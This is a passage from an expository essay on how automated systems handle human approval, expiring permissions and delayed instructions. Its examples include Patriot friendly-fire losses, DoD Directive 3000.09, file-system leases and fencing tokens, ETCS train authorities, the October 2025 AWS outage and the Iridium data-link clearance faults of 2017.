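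Even so, the results suggest that a person's approval is weaker evidence than designers tend to assume. If the action with a harm of 5,000 goes to a reviewer who, like the group that approved every action, stops 60 per cent of the wrong attempts, the expected harm falls from 50 to 20. That still outweighs the expected benefit of 9.9, so the result is about −10, worse than the −5 for doing nothing. One person's quick approval is not enough protection for an action like that, and a designer should add a better check or remove the action from the system's authority.

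No group in the study supervised an assistant that acted when it got no answer, so the experiment measures how well consent works but can't show whether a veto would have worked better or worse.

### The case for a veto

Waiting can be the more dangerous choice. If several missiles are approaching a ship and the crew must approve each interception, one may hit while they are still considering the one before it. When waiting does more harm than a wasted shot, the accuracy required by the decision rule falls below zero, so the system should fire however unsure it is. This holds only if a wrong shot would just waste an interceptor, and would not hit something like an airliner.

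Asking for consent also takes up people's attention. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, someone with 300 requests a day would spend 40 minutes answering them, nearly all of it on actions that were fine. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely they examined a request depended partly on time pressure and trust in the agent. The researchers warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

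With a veto, an operator no longer has to press a button for each harmless action but still has to read about it, so one who reads every notice carefully saves very little time. Most of the saving comes from notices that nobody reads, and those actions go ahead unchecked. Yan's figures also show little sign that fewer requests make people more careful. Those who saw ten requests approved a slightly larger share of the overreaching actions than those who saw 18. However, fatigue may take days of work to develop, in which case an 11-minute session would miss it.

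A veto works best for actions that are frequent, urgent and easy to undo, and the pilots' preferences followed a similar pattern. It also needs a stop control that people can use in time, without searching through menus. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, while far fewer involved taking over manually.

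Designers can combine the two approaches in one system. An email assistant could archive messages after a countdown but delete them only with explicit approval. A machine can also take a smaller, reversible step while it waits, as when a car slows down before anyone has decided whether it should stop.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The argument for speed is strongest in air defence, but two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed its limits. The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its most automatic mode, it can fire unless its crew intervenes.

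On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic. According to the board, they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

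This crew did decide to fire, so the accident was a failure of consent. They had little time and no other view of the sky, which left them almost nothing to check the machine's classification against. Human approval adds little to a machine's classification when the person sees only what the machine shows.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported that the system operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had prepared for, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first month. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

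Even an accurate classifier can be unreliable when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the system recognises all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false targets in 41,000 flights, so only about 69 per cent of the objects it labelled as missiles would be missiles. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, the figure would be above 99 per cent. The value of *p* in the decision rule therefore depends on the mix of missiles and friendly flights as well as on the software, so a setting chosen for one war may not suit another.

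### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the link fails

The US military's rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, distinguish autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they could not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already chosen. This was a limited consent rule. It prevented a broken link from widening the weapon's authority, but it did not require the weapon to abandon a target that an operator had approved before the link failed.

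The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version on 25 January 2023, and its policy section does not repeat the sentence about lost communications. It requires more generally that both kinds of weapon complete an attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. When the link is down, no input can arrive, so a weapon that has passed those limits must end the attack. Within the limits, the requirement allows an autonomous weapon to go on selecting targets without contact.

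Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, compares the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The limit on area is new, and he concludes that the department is not allowed to field weapons that are unbounded in time and place. Other changes loosen the policy. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would meet these requirements, but now it has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

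Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, contrary to a common belief. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for veto designs. Some of these are exempt from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. They are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and they must target equipment, not people. Under the decision rule, a veto is reasonable here because waiting could lead to many deaths. However, "equipment" includes aircraft with people in them, as the Patriot losses showed.

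Under the 2012 version, this exemption applied only where people were at the same place as the weapon. Scharre explains that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition and also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If an uncrewed ship loses its link, a supervisor on shore can no longer veto a shot, and nobody is on board to shut the weapon down by hand.

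The directive's wording may change again. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because there is still no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. For an uncrewed ship that has lost contact, a plain statement of whether its weapons may keep firing would matter more than a new definition.

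## How does an authority that expires work?

An order to revoke a permission can get lost. Suppose a controller orders a remote machine to stop using a crane and hears nothing back. The order may never have reached the machine, or the machine may have obeyed and its reply may have been lost. Repeating the order doesn't help while the link is down. The controller can't safely let anyone else use the crane until contact returns, and she can't tell when that will be.

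If the permission has an end time, she only has to wait for it, because both sides knew the deadline before they lost contact.

### The lease of 1989

The standard design comes from a problem with shared files. Computers on a network keep local copies of files because fetching them each time is slow, but a copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. In a later version of the Andrew file system, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the server notified each computer when a file changed. If it could not reach one, it allowed the change anyway, and that computer could unknowingly keep using the old copy. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

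Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving each copy a time limit instead. Their example is a workstation with no disk of its own, whose user runs a typesetting program stored on the server:

1. **Grant.** The workstation fetches the program and receives a lease of, say, 10 seconds with it. The server promises that nobody will change the file during that time without the workstation's approval.
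2. **Term.** Five seconds later the user runs the program again. The workstation uses its own copy and does not contact the server.
3. **Renewal.** Once the 10 seconds have passed, the workstation must ask the server to extend the lease before it uses the copy again. If the file has changed in the meantime, it gets the new version.
4. **Lapse.** Somebody wants to install a new version while leases are running. The server asks every holder to approve, and each one that does so discards its copy. If one holder doesn't answer, the server waits until that holder's lease has run out and then installs the new version.

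A crashed workstation or a cut cable can therefore delay a change by at most 10 seconds, and no working computer uses an outdated copy in the meantime.

A server that crashes and restarts must still honour the leases it granted, even though it may have lost its record of them. The simplest solution is to record the longest term it has ever granted and, after a restart, block all changes for that long. The server also stops granting new leases on a file while a change is waiting, because otherwise new readers could keep delaying the change for ever.

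For system files that almost every computer uses and hardly anyone changes, Gray and Cheriton suggest a simpler arrangement. The server regularly broadcasts one lease extension that covers all these files. When somebody wants to change one, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old lease to run out, so the server doesn't have to know who holds a copy or collect any replies. They saw a wider use for this reasoning, in which a computer can "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

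### When the holder has to begin stopping

A workstation can stop using a file instantly, but a crane or a vehicle needs time to come to rest. Let *L* be the term of the lease, *e* the largest possible disagreement between the two clocks, and *B* the longest time the holder needs to stop. By its own clock, the holder must begin to stop no later than

*L* − *e* − *B*

after the start of the term. With a 10-second term, 0.1 seconds of clock disagreement and a 2-second stop, that is 10 − 0.1 − 2 = 7.9 seconds.

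In the worst case, the holder's clock is 0.1 seconds behind. When it shows 7.9, the grantor's clock shows 8.0. The crane comes to rest two seconds later, at 10.0 on the grantor's clock, the earliest the grantor may give it to somebody else. If the holder's clock is 0.1 seconds ahead, the crane comes to rest at 9.8, 0.2 seconds earlier than necessary.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease fails if the grantor's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the lease then expires by the grantor's clock while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder request extensions sooner than necessary.

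The calculation also assumes that both sides start counting at the same moment. If the grantor sends the message "10 seconds" and the holder starts counting when it arrives, the holder must also subtract the delivery time. If delivery can take up to 0.5 seconds, the holder must begin to stop by 7.4 seconds. A holder that doesn't know how long delivery took can count from when it sent its request. This is safe because the grantor cannot have started the term before then, although the holder loses some of the term.

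If the sender gives a length of time instead of a clock time such as 14:30:10, the two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day. They only have to run at nearly the same speed. Two clocks that drift apart by 100 parts per million differ by a thousandth of a second after 10 seconds, but by more than 8 seconds after a day.

A holder that wants to keep working has to renew well before 7.9 seconds. If one attempt can take a full second, asking at 4.9 leaves room for three. In a very short lease there may be no usable time left at all. Gray and Cheriton note that having no lease is better than having one that has run out by the time it arrives, because other users still have to wait for it and the holder gains nothing. (They also worked out how long a term should be, which involves weighing the cost of renewals against the cost of waiting.)

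The safety margin can also go on the grantor's side. The holder may then work for the full 10 seconds before it begins to stop, and the grantor waits until 12.1 seconds before reassigning the crane. Either arrangement works, but the two designers have to agree on one. If each assumes the other has allowed for the stopping time, the two users overlap by up to 2.1 seconds.

### A holder that sleeps through its deadline

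The formula works only if the holder detects when 7.9 seconds have passed, but a computer program can stop running without detecting it. Many programming languages periodically pause a program to free memory it no longer needs, which is called garbage collection. These pauses usually last a fraction of a second, but Kleppmann (2016) notes that some have lasted several minutes.

He describes a program that takes out a lease on a file, reads it, and then pauses. The lease runs out, and a second program takes a new lease and changes the file. The first program then resumes where it stopped, with no sign that time has passed, and overwrites the second program's changes. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault.

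A program that checks the time just before it writes can still write after its lease has ended because, as Kleppmann explains, it can pause between the check and the write. Putting the two steps closer together cannot remove this gap. A network delay has the same effect, because a request sent before the lease ends can reach the file afterward. In one incident at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

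The holder of a lease can't be relied on to notice that the lease has expired, so the storage server has to check each change. With each lease, the lock service issues a number higher than the last, called a fencing token. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets number 33 and pauses. The second program gets 34 and sends its change with that number attached. When the first program resumes and sends its change with number 33, the storage server has already received 34, so it refuses the change. This check doesn't require a clock or the reason the request is late. The etcd project, which makes software for coordinating computers, publishes two small programs for reproducing the fault and the repair.

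Programs have to send the token when they read as well as when they write. Suppose the second program reads the file without sending its token, 34. If the first program then resumes and writes with token 33, the server accepts the write because it has not yet received a higher one. The second program then writes its own version, based on what it read earlier, and overwrites the first program's change. If the second program had sent its token when it read the file, the server would have refused the first program's write. Kleppmann therefore recommends checking tokens on every access.

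Fencing tokens stop an old holder only after a newer holder has appeared. If a permission has expired and nobody else has received one, number 33 is still the highest, so the server will accept it. To end someone's access altogether, the resource must also check the end time, as a hotel lock does with a key card.

Kleppmann's article criticized Redlock, a method in which a program holds a lock if at least three of five servers grant it. Redlock doesn't issue fencing tokens, and it depends on the servers' clocks. Suppose one program has the lock from servers A, B and C, and C's clock jumps forward, so the lock expires early on C. A second program can then get the lock from C, D and E, and both programs have a majority. This is the problem of a grantor's fast clock that Gray and Cheriton had warned about, in a system with five grantors. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied the next day.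 Kleppmann conceded that the reply made some good points but kept his conclusion.

How much protection a lease needs depends on its purpose. Kleppmann distinguishes between leases that only prevent wasted work and leases that prevent damage. If two programs send the same notification, a user gets two emails, and elaborate protection isn't justified. If both change a patient's drug dose, the result may be serious. Fencing also requires a resource that can compare numbers, such as a storage server or a valve with its own controller. An open stretch of road can't do this, so fencing can't keep a car off it.

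### The European Train Control System

A time limit alone is often the wrong tool, as the example of a train shows. A train travelling at 200 kilometres an hour and slowing by half a metre per second every second needs about 111 seconds and 3.1 kilometres to stop. In the formula, *B* is 111 seconds, so a 10-second lease would end before the brakes had slowed the train much.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) limits a train's permission to move mainly by distance. In level 2, the train is in continuous radio contact with a control computer called a radio block centre, which sends it a movement authority, or permission to run as far as a stated point on the track. The equipment on board supervises the speed so that the train can stop before that point. If the radio fails, the equipment still has the end point stored, and it doesn't need an accurate clock to enforce the limit.

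According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), the control centre can extend a movement authority but cannot revoke it, and can shorten it only with the train's cooperation. This makes sense because a train already close to the new end point could not stop in time. In an emergency the centre can send a stop message, but it works only if the train receives it.

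ETCS adds two time limits to the distance limit. The first applies to individual sections of track, since a movement authority can consist of several sections and each may have a timer. *Section timer*, a definition published by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), explains that when the timer reaches a value set by the trackside equipment, the section is no longer available and the movement authority shrinks accordingly. Signallers can use this to take back track that a train hasn't reached, for instance because the train has stood in a station longer than planned. As with a lease on a file, the trackside equipment must wait until the timer on the train has certainly run out before it offers the section to another train. The authority can also specify a point at which the timer stops. A train that passes this point before the timer runs out keeps the section, so the permission does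 not lapse when the train is too close to stop.

The second time limit applies to silence. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the longest time, in seconds, that a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. The messages thus also serve as a heartbeat. Each national railway chooses the value and also what happens when the time is up. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the official handbook for drivers, lists three possible reactions:

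- The train trips, which means that the emergency brake stops it and the driver has to follow a set procedure before moving again.
- The service brake, which is gentler, slows the train.
- Nothing happens.

The limit doesn't apply in areas that the railway has marked as radio holes, where it knows that there is no coverage.

The second reaction can be undone. If a new message arrives while the train is slowing down, the brake releases, so a short interruption only slows the train. If the train stops without receiving a new authority, its existing authority shrinks to its current position. The driver must then tell the signaller what happened and wait for permission to continue.

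If a railway chooses no reaction, the distance limit and any section timers still apply, so a train that loses contact can run no further than the end of its authority. However, it cannot receive warning of anything that has changed since the last message, such as a landslide on track that was clear when the centre gave it to the train. A railway with patchy radio coverage might reasonably decide that frequent stops in open country are the greater nuisance, or even the greater danger.

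On German lines, a train applies its service brake 40 seconds after the radio block centre created the last message the train received, according to DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), a list of settings from the company that then ran most of Germany's railway network. At 200 kilometres an hour, a train covers about 2.2 kilometres in that time. The timer measures the age of the information on board, so a message that took 15 seconds to arrive leaves only 25 seconds before the train brakes. If the timer restarted at each arrival, it would not detect a link that delivered every message a minute late.

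### Track warrants in North America

On many North American railway lines without signals, a dispatcher gives a train crew permission by radio to use a stretch of main track. The crew writes down this permission, called a track warrant, and reads it back. A warrant can include a time limit. Under the General Code of Operating Rules, a rule book shared by many North American railways, the train must be clear of the track by that time unless the crew has obtained another warrant. But if the time runs out and the crew cannot reach the dispatcher, the authority continues until they can.

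This is the opposite of how a lease on a file works, because a track warrant both permits the crew to move and protects them. The dispatcher promises not to let another train into the same stretch without special precautions. In the file system, the server's guarantee can safely end at the deadline because the holder has stopped using its copy by then. A train, however, may still be on the line at the deadline. If it has broken down, *B* in the formula could be several hours. On a line without signals, the dispatcher usually has no equipment that shows where the train is, and learns that the track is empty only when the crew reports it. If the protection lapsed automatically, the dispatcher could send a second train into the first.

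A stricter rule could end the permission to move and keep the protection. ETCS does roughly this when a train that has lost contact stops and its authority shrinks to the place where it is standing. Under such a rule, a crew with a track warrant that lost contact in a valley with poor reception would have to stay there, even though driving on a few miles would probably restore contact with the dispatcher. Extending both the permission and the protection prevents the railway from using the track for other traffic for a while, but it puts nobody in danger.

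The time limit on a track warrant therefore tells the crew when to be off the track or call the dispatcher. The dispatcher can use it to plan the next train, but must hear from the crew before acting on the plan. More generally, a designer can let a permission lapse on its own only if the lapse does nothing except restrict the holder. If the lapse would also remove a protection, somebody must first confirm that the holder no longer needs that protection.

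### The AWS outage of October 2025

Even a safe lapse can be disruptive, because a single fault can stop thousands of holders from renewing at the same time. This happened in October 2025 in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS describes the events in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

The first fault was a case of a delayed holder acting on an old check. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Automated programs update its entries in the internet's address directory by applying a series of plans, each newer than the last. One program checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but was then unusually delayed. During the delay, a second program applied a much newer plan. The first program then overwrote that plan with its old one, because it had checked only once,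 at the start. The second program deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed all of the database's addresses in the region. A directory that rejected any plan with a lower number than the last would have prevented the overwriting, as a fencing token does.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, runs them on physical servers. Management computers hold a lease on each server, and to keep it they must complete a check of the server every few minutes. The check depends on the DynamoDB database, so while DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and leases across the region gradually expired.

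| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB's addresses disappear and the lease checks begin to fail |
| 2:25 AM, 20 October | DynamoDB's addresses are back and the management computers start to set up new leases |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting management computers |
| 5:28 AM | Every server in the region has a lease again |
| 10:36 AM | A backlog of network settings for new virtual computers clears |
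| 1:50 PM | EC2 works normally |

The database was down for a little over two and a half hours, but restoring the leases took another three. There were so many servers that attempts to set up a lease timed out before the management computers could finish them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue as new work. The management computers were fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". The company had no established procedure for recovering from this, and its engineers tried several other measures before the restarts, which emptied the queues.

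AWS has not published the number of servers or the time allowed for each attempt, but made-up figures show how the collapse works. Suppose 100,000 servers need a new lease at once, the management computers can process 500 attempts a second, and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. In the first minute, 30,000 servers get their leases. The other 70,000 attempts expire, and each of those servers sends a new one, which joins the queue behind the expired ones. If the management computers still process the expired attempts, they need 140 seconds to do so, and by then the new attempts have expired too. Every minute, retries add another 140 seconds of work, so the queue can never recover by itself, although the computers could have served every server in 200 seconds if the attempts had not expired.

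Emptying the queue and admitting servers in groups solves the problem. A group of 25,000 takes 50 seconds, which is within the limit, and four groups cover all 100,000 servers. AWS's engineers did much the same when they restricted incoming work and restarted the machines. The queue of robotaxi requests in the San Francisco blackout was less severe in one respect, because requests were still worth answering after a long wait. Agents could therefore work through the backlog once new requests slowed down.

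As with Waymo's remote agents, average load does not predict this, because renewals are normally spread over several minutes. AWS says it is building more tests of this recovery at scale. It is also improving the limits on incoming work in the system that distributes network settings, so that they depend on the length of the queue.

The effect of a lapsed lease on customers depended on the default the designers had chosen. A server without a lease accepted no new virtual computers, and customers who tried to start one got an insufficient-capacity error. But the virtual computers already on that server kept running. If the designers had chosen to shut down every server whose lease ran out, a fault in one database would have switched off much of the region.

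The default in Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, worked less well. The computers in a Redshift cluster use credentials that expire, and if they are not refreshed, an automated process replaces the computers. During the outage EC2 could not supply replacements, so some clusters got stuck halfway through the process and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the database had recovered.

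## What happens when an instruction arrives too late?

Unlike a lease, most instructions have no end time. When an air traffic controller tells a crew to climb, she means now, while the level above them is free. If the message arrives hours late, it is still genuine and intact, but obeying it could be dangerous. A check for forged or garbled messages will let it through, so the receiver also has to check how old it is.

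### The Iridium clearances of 2017

Aircraft far out over the oceans are beyond the range of ordinary VHF radio. Controllers and crews can instead exchange text messages through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), which runs over satellite networks such as Iridium and Inmarsat, or over high-frequency (HF) radio, which reaches much further than VHF. An instruction to change level appears on a cockpit display, and the crew accepts or refuses it.

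Selleck (2017), in *Iridium fault prompts ban by Oceanic ATC*, describes two cases in which a delayed instruction reached the wrong flight. In one, on 12 September 2017, an Alaska Airlines aircraft lost its Iridium connection when its communications unit failed, and a controller's message did not get through. On the aircraft's next flight, a power reset restored the connection and the network delivered the waiting message. The unit did not detect that the message was old, and the crew took it for a current instruction and climbed 1,000 feet. Airliners at cruising height are usually separated vertically by that distance, so such a climb can take an aircraft to a level that a controller has assigned to another aircraft.

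The other aircraft, flown by Hawaiian Airlines out of Oakland, had both Iridium and Inmarsat. A controller sent a message over Iridium, but the aircraft switched to Inmarsat before it arrived. About 23 hours later, on the next flight, the Iridium connection reactivated and the message appeared as a current instruction. This crew queried it and did not climb.

According to the business-aviation association NBAA (2017), Iridium's system met the American regulator's specifications and kept trying to deliver a message for up to 24 hours. That would be good service for most messages, but it is the wrong default for a clearance. A crew that gets an old clearance may follow it, whereas a controller who gets no reply can call the crew by radio.

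It is less clear whether the crews could have seen how old the messages were. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, warned in *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017) that crews cannot see when a controller sent a message. NBAA wrote that pilots can see the time stamps. Both may be right about different aircraft. Even a visible stamp is weak protection, because the crew has to compare it with the clock every time. If it shows only the time of day, a message exactly 24 hours old looks new.

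IFALPA advised crews to do as the Hawaiian crew had done and query any change of level they hadn't asked for. This wouldn't help a crew that had just requested a climb, because they could mistake an old clearance for the reply to their request.

### The bans and the repair

Several control centres banned the use of Iridium for data link:

| Control centre | Start of ban | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
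| Auckland | 8 October | Text messages |
| Anchorage, Oakland, New York | 13 October | Text messages and automatic position reports |
| Brazil (Atlântico) | 15 October | Text messages |
| Japan (Fukuoka) | 16 October | Text messages and automatic position reports |
| Chile | By 18 October | Text messages and automatic position reports |

Aircraft affected by a full ban had to use HF radio or another satellite service. Four centres on the North Atlantic imposed no ban, according to Mumford's *Oceanic ATC's tell us their position on Iridium Satcom* (2017). Shanwick and Santa Maria decided against one for the time being. Gander relied on alerts that warn its controllers as soon as an aircraft deviates from its clearance, and Reykjavik used HF most of the time anyway. Gander's alerts would have detected a climb like the Alaska crew's only after it had begun, but they work whatever the cause of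 the deviation.

Iridium changed the queue on the ground, so no aircraft needed new software. Every minute, its system now cancelled any message more than four minutes old. A message just under the limit at one check could stay in the queue until the next, so the network could still deliver messages up to about five minutes old. Tests in late October confirmed that figure, and Mumford (2017) reported in *Iridium Fault Fixed* on 2 November that all the centres had withdrawn their bans.

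The repair limits the delay in one company's queue, but a message passes through several companies' computers on its way to an aircraft. In early 2024 the FAA, the American regulator, had a run of data link outages, most of which appeared to come from a queueing problem between Iridium's servers and Collins/ARINC's. A check on board the aircraft covers delays anywhere along the route.

### How the message latency monitor works

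The message latency monitor is such a check. It existed before the Iridium cases, and its limit is fixed at 40 seconds on aircraft equipped for the European version of data link. But not every operator took it seriously. Albright, a business-jet pilot, recalls that his aircraft's manufacturer dismissed the timer as old technology and told customers not to worry about it.

New Zealand began using the monitor in its oceanic airspace in June 2018. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022) sets out the procedure:

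1. **Limit.** When an aircraft enters the airspace and the data link is working, the control centre's computer automatically sends "SET MAX UPLINK DELAY VALUE TO 300 SECONDS".
2. **Setting.** The crew accepts the message and enters the value in the flight computer. (On some aircraft this happens automatically.)
3. **Instruction.** Later, a controller sends a clearance with a time stamp of, say, 10:00:00.
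4. **Check.** When the clearance arrives, the aircraft compares the stamp with its own clock. At 10:04 it displays the message normally. At 10:06 the message is too old.
5. **Reaction.** An Airbus does not show the late message to the crew. It sends the controller an error message asking her to resend the clearance or call by voice. A Boeing displays the message with a warning that it is late.

ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin for the North Atlantic, told crews who received such a warning to call the controller by voice and not to act on the instruction until the controller had clarified it.

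Airbus's version is fail-closed, and it doesn't depend on a busy crew noticing a warning. It also tells the controller at once that her instruction has not taken effect. But if the monitor is wrong, a valid instruction never reaches the crew. A Boeing crew at least knows that the controller wants something and can ask what it is.

Some aircraft have a faulty monitor or none. Controllers can't adapt the message to each aircraft type, so they send it to every aircraft with data link, and crews without a working monitor are supposed to add "TIMER NOT AVAILABLE" to their reply. About 5 per cent of the aircraft in New Zealand's airspace reply that they can't set the limit. Their protection against late messages still depends on the networks and on the crew suspecting a delay.

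### What New Zealand's rejected messages show

Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2020) covers January 2019 to June 2020. During that time the control centre sent 116,377 messages to Airbus aircraft, which rejected 101 of them, or about one in 1,150. The rate depended strongly on the link:

| Link | Rejections | Share of messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HF radio | 43 | 4% |
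| Iridium | 21 | 0.07% |
| Inmarsat | 25 | 0.03% |

These rates imply that HF carried only about 1,100 messages, or 1 per cent of the total, but more than 40 per cent of those rejected. In 32 of the 43 HF cases, the aircraft was using Inmarsat at the time, so a faster route probably existed. The log also includes a message that the network could not deliver by satellite and eventually delivered by VHF. A backup link increases the chance that a message will arrive, but some of the messages it delivers are already too old to use. Iridium's 24 hours of retries had the same drawback to a greater degree.

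Between March and June 2020, when the pandemic had cut traffic to about a quarter of its earlier level, the centre received no rejections. If rejections had fallen in proportion to traffic, from the earlier rate of seven a month, there would have been about seven in those four months. Less crowded networks may explain the difference, but late messages tend to come in clusters, so it could also be chance. The rate stayed low over the following year, with 12 rejections in 24,266 messages, according to Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2021). Airways New Zealand's *NZZO Latency Monitor Implementation* (2022) attributes a new cluster in June 2022 to a software fault at a communications provider.

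All these figures are for Airbus aircraft, which report late messages automatically. About two-thirds of the centre's messages in the 2020 review went to other aircraft, and nobody counted how many of those arrived late.

### When the aircraft's clock is wrong

Ten of the 101 rejections had nothing to do with the network. The aircraft's clock was wrong, so the monitor miscalculated the age of the message:

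apparent age = true age + the amount by which the aircraft's clock is ahead

If the aircraft's clock is six minutes ahead, a message that took 10 seconds to arrive seems to be 370 seconds old, and the aircraft rejects it. Resending doesn't help, because the new message will seem just as old. One aircraft rejected four messages in about four hours for this reason. The controller has to give the instruction by voice, and the error message she sees wrongly lists the network as the cause.

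A clock that is behind is more dangerous, as it is for a lease holder. If the clock is six minutes behind, a 10-minute-old message appears to be four minutes old, and the crew sees it as current. The aircraft sends no rejection, so we can't tell from the New Zealand figures how often this happened.

Software can cause the same trouble even when the clock is correct. Airbus aircraft rejected two messages that were only 14 and 16 seconds old because of a fault that occurred when the hour changed while a message was in transit. More recently, GPS interference has given some aircraft the wrong time. Central Reporting Agency's *Future Air Navigation System (FANS) Problem Report (PR) Briefing* (2025) mentions several such reports. It also describes an Airbus that rejected several messages and stamped its replies with earlier times than the messages it was answering. Airbus was still investigating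 the cause.

### Delay in the railway standard EN 50159

Railway engineers had already classified delay as a fault of its own. The European standard EN 50159, published in the Netherlands by NEN (2010), deals with safety messages that travel over networks the railway can't fully trust. In an annex, it defines a message as "useful information originated by a source to be delivered within a time ∆t". By this definition, a correct message that misses its deadline has failed. The standard lists seven threats and the defences that can work against each:

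| Threat | Defences |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Deletion | Sequence number |
| Insertion of an extra message | Sequence number, identification of the sender, identification procedure, feedback |
| Change of order | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Corruption | Error-detecting code, cryptography |
| Delay | Time stamp, time-out |
| Masquerade (a false sender) | Cryptography, identification procedure, feedback |

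Cryptography can prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but it does not protect against delay. Sequence numbers don't either, since messages can all be late and still arrive in the right order. The standard also warns that a network that stores data may delay it, as happened with Iridium seven years later. A new edition passed its approval vote in May 2026, according to iTeh's *EN 50159* (2026), and the 2025 draft of that edition keeps delay on the list.

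Time-outs suit messages that come at regular intervals. A train under ETCS, for example, can brake when messages from its control centre stop. An aircrew doesn't know when the next clearance is due, so they can't tell from silence that one is missing. The sender can set a time limit for the reply and learn that something is wrong if none comes, but her message stays in the queue. A controller in the Alaska case could have noticed the missing reply within minutes, and the network would still have delivered the clearance on the next flight.

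Time stamps can also help engineers find the cause of a delay. In 2004 Australia reported to an international aviation meeting that its controllers were receiving old position reports from aircraft. Analysts compared the stamps with the times of receipt and found that 243 of the 27,968 reports that reached the Brisbane centre in February had taken more than five minutes. They mapped the late reports and found that they came from particular places and aircraft types. Investigators traced the problem to a satellite unit that stored messages while the aircraft moved from one satellite beam to another.

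EN 50159 describes a way to check a message's age that works even when the two sides' clocks disagree. The receiver first sends a time stamp from its own clock, and the other side returns that stamp with its next message. Suppose an aircraft's clock is six minutes wrong. The aircraft sends a stamp of 10:00, and two minutes later it receives an instruction with that stamp attached. The controller's computer can't have sent the instruction before it received the stamp, so the instruction is at most two minutes old. The method relies only on the aircraft's clock running at the right speed. It adds traffic, because the aircraft has to keep supplying recent stamps.

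### What an age limit cannot catch

EN 50159 also requires designers to consider the time between checking a time stamp and using the information. A clearance that is 299 seconds old passes the New Zealand check. Controllers who use data link to space aircraft closely expect crews to be able to answer within a minute, so a crew might accept that clearance when it is almost six minutes old. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers nearly 48 nautical miles in that time.

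A recent message can also be out of date. Suppose a controller sends an instruction to climb at 10:00, gets no reply, and cancels it by voice at 10:02. The original message arrives at 10:04, well within the limit, so the monitor accepts it and the crew has to recognise it as the cancelled instruction. A shorter limit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the controller can change her mind seconds after sending. Approvals given to software agents can become outdated in the same way.

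If the cancellation also went by data link, the aircraft could compare the two messages and reject the older one, much as a storage server rejects a request with an old fencing token. That works only when every instruction passes through the system that compares them, and a voice call has no sequence number to compare.

The monitor also does not check whether the sender has authority over the flight. The Central Reporting Agency, which investigates data link faults, describes an aircraft in Oakland's oceanic airspace that received a clearance to climb from a test system. Somebody had connected the aircraft to that system while it was on the ground between flights, and the connection stayed open after take-off. The crew evidently believed they were in contact with Oakland, and it took calls over HF radio to sort out the mistake. The clearance had just been sent, so an age limit would not have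 blocked it. The test system's operator has since added a timer that ends every connection after 20 minutes.

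## How long should the time limit be?

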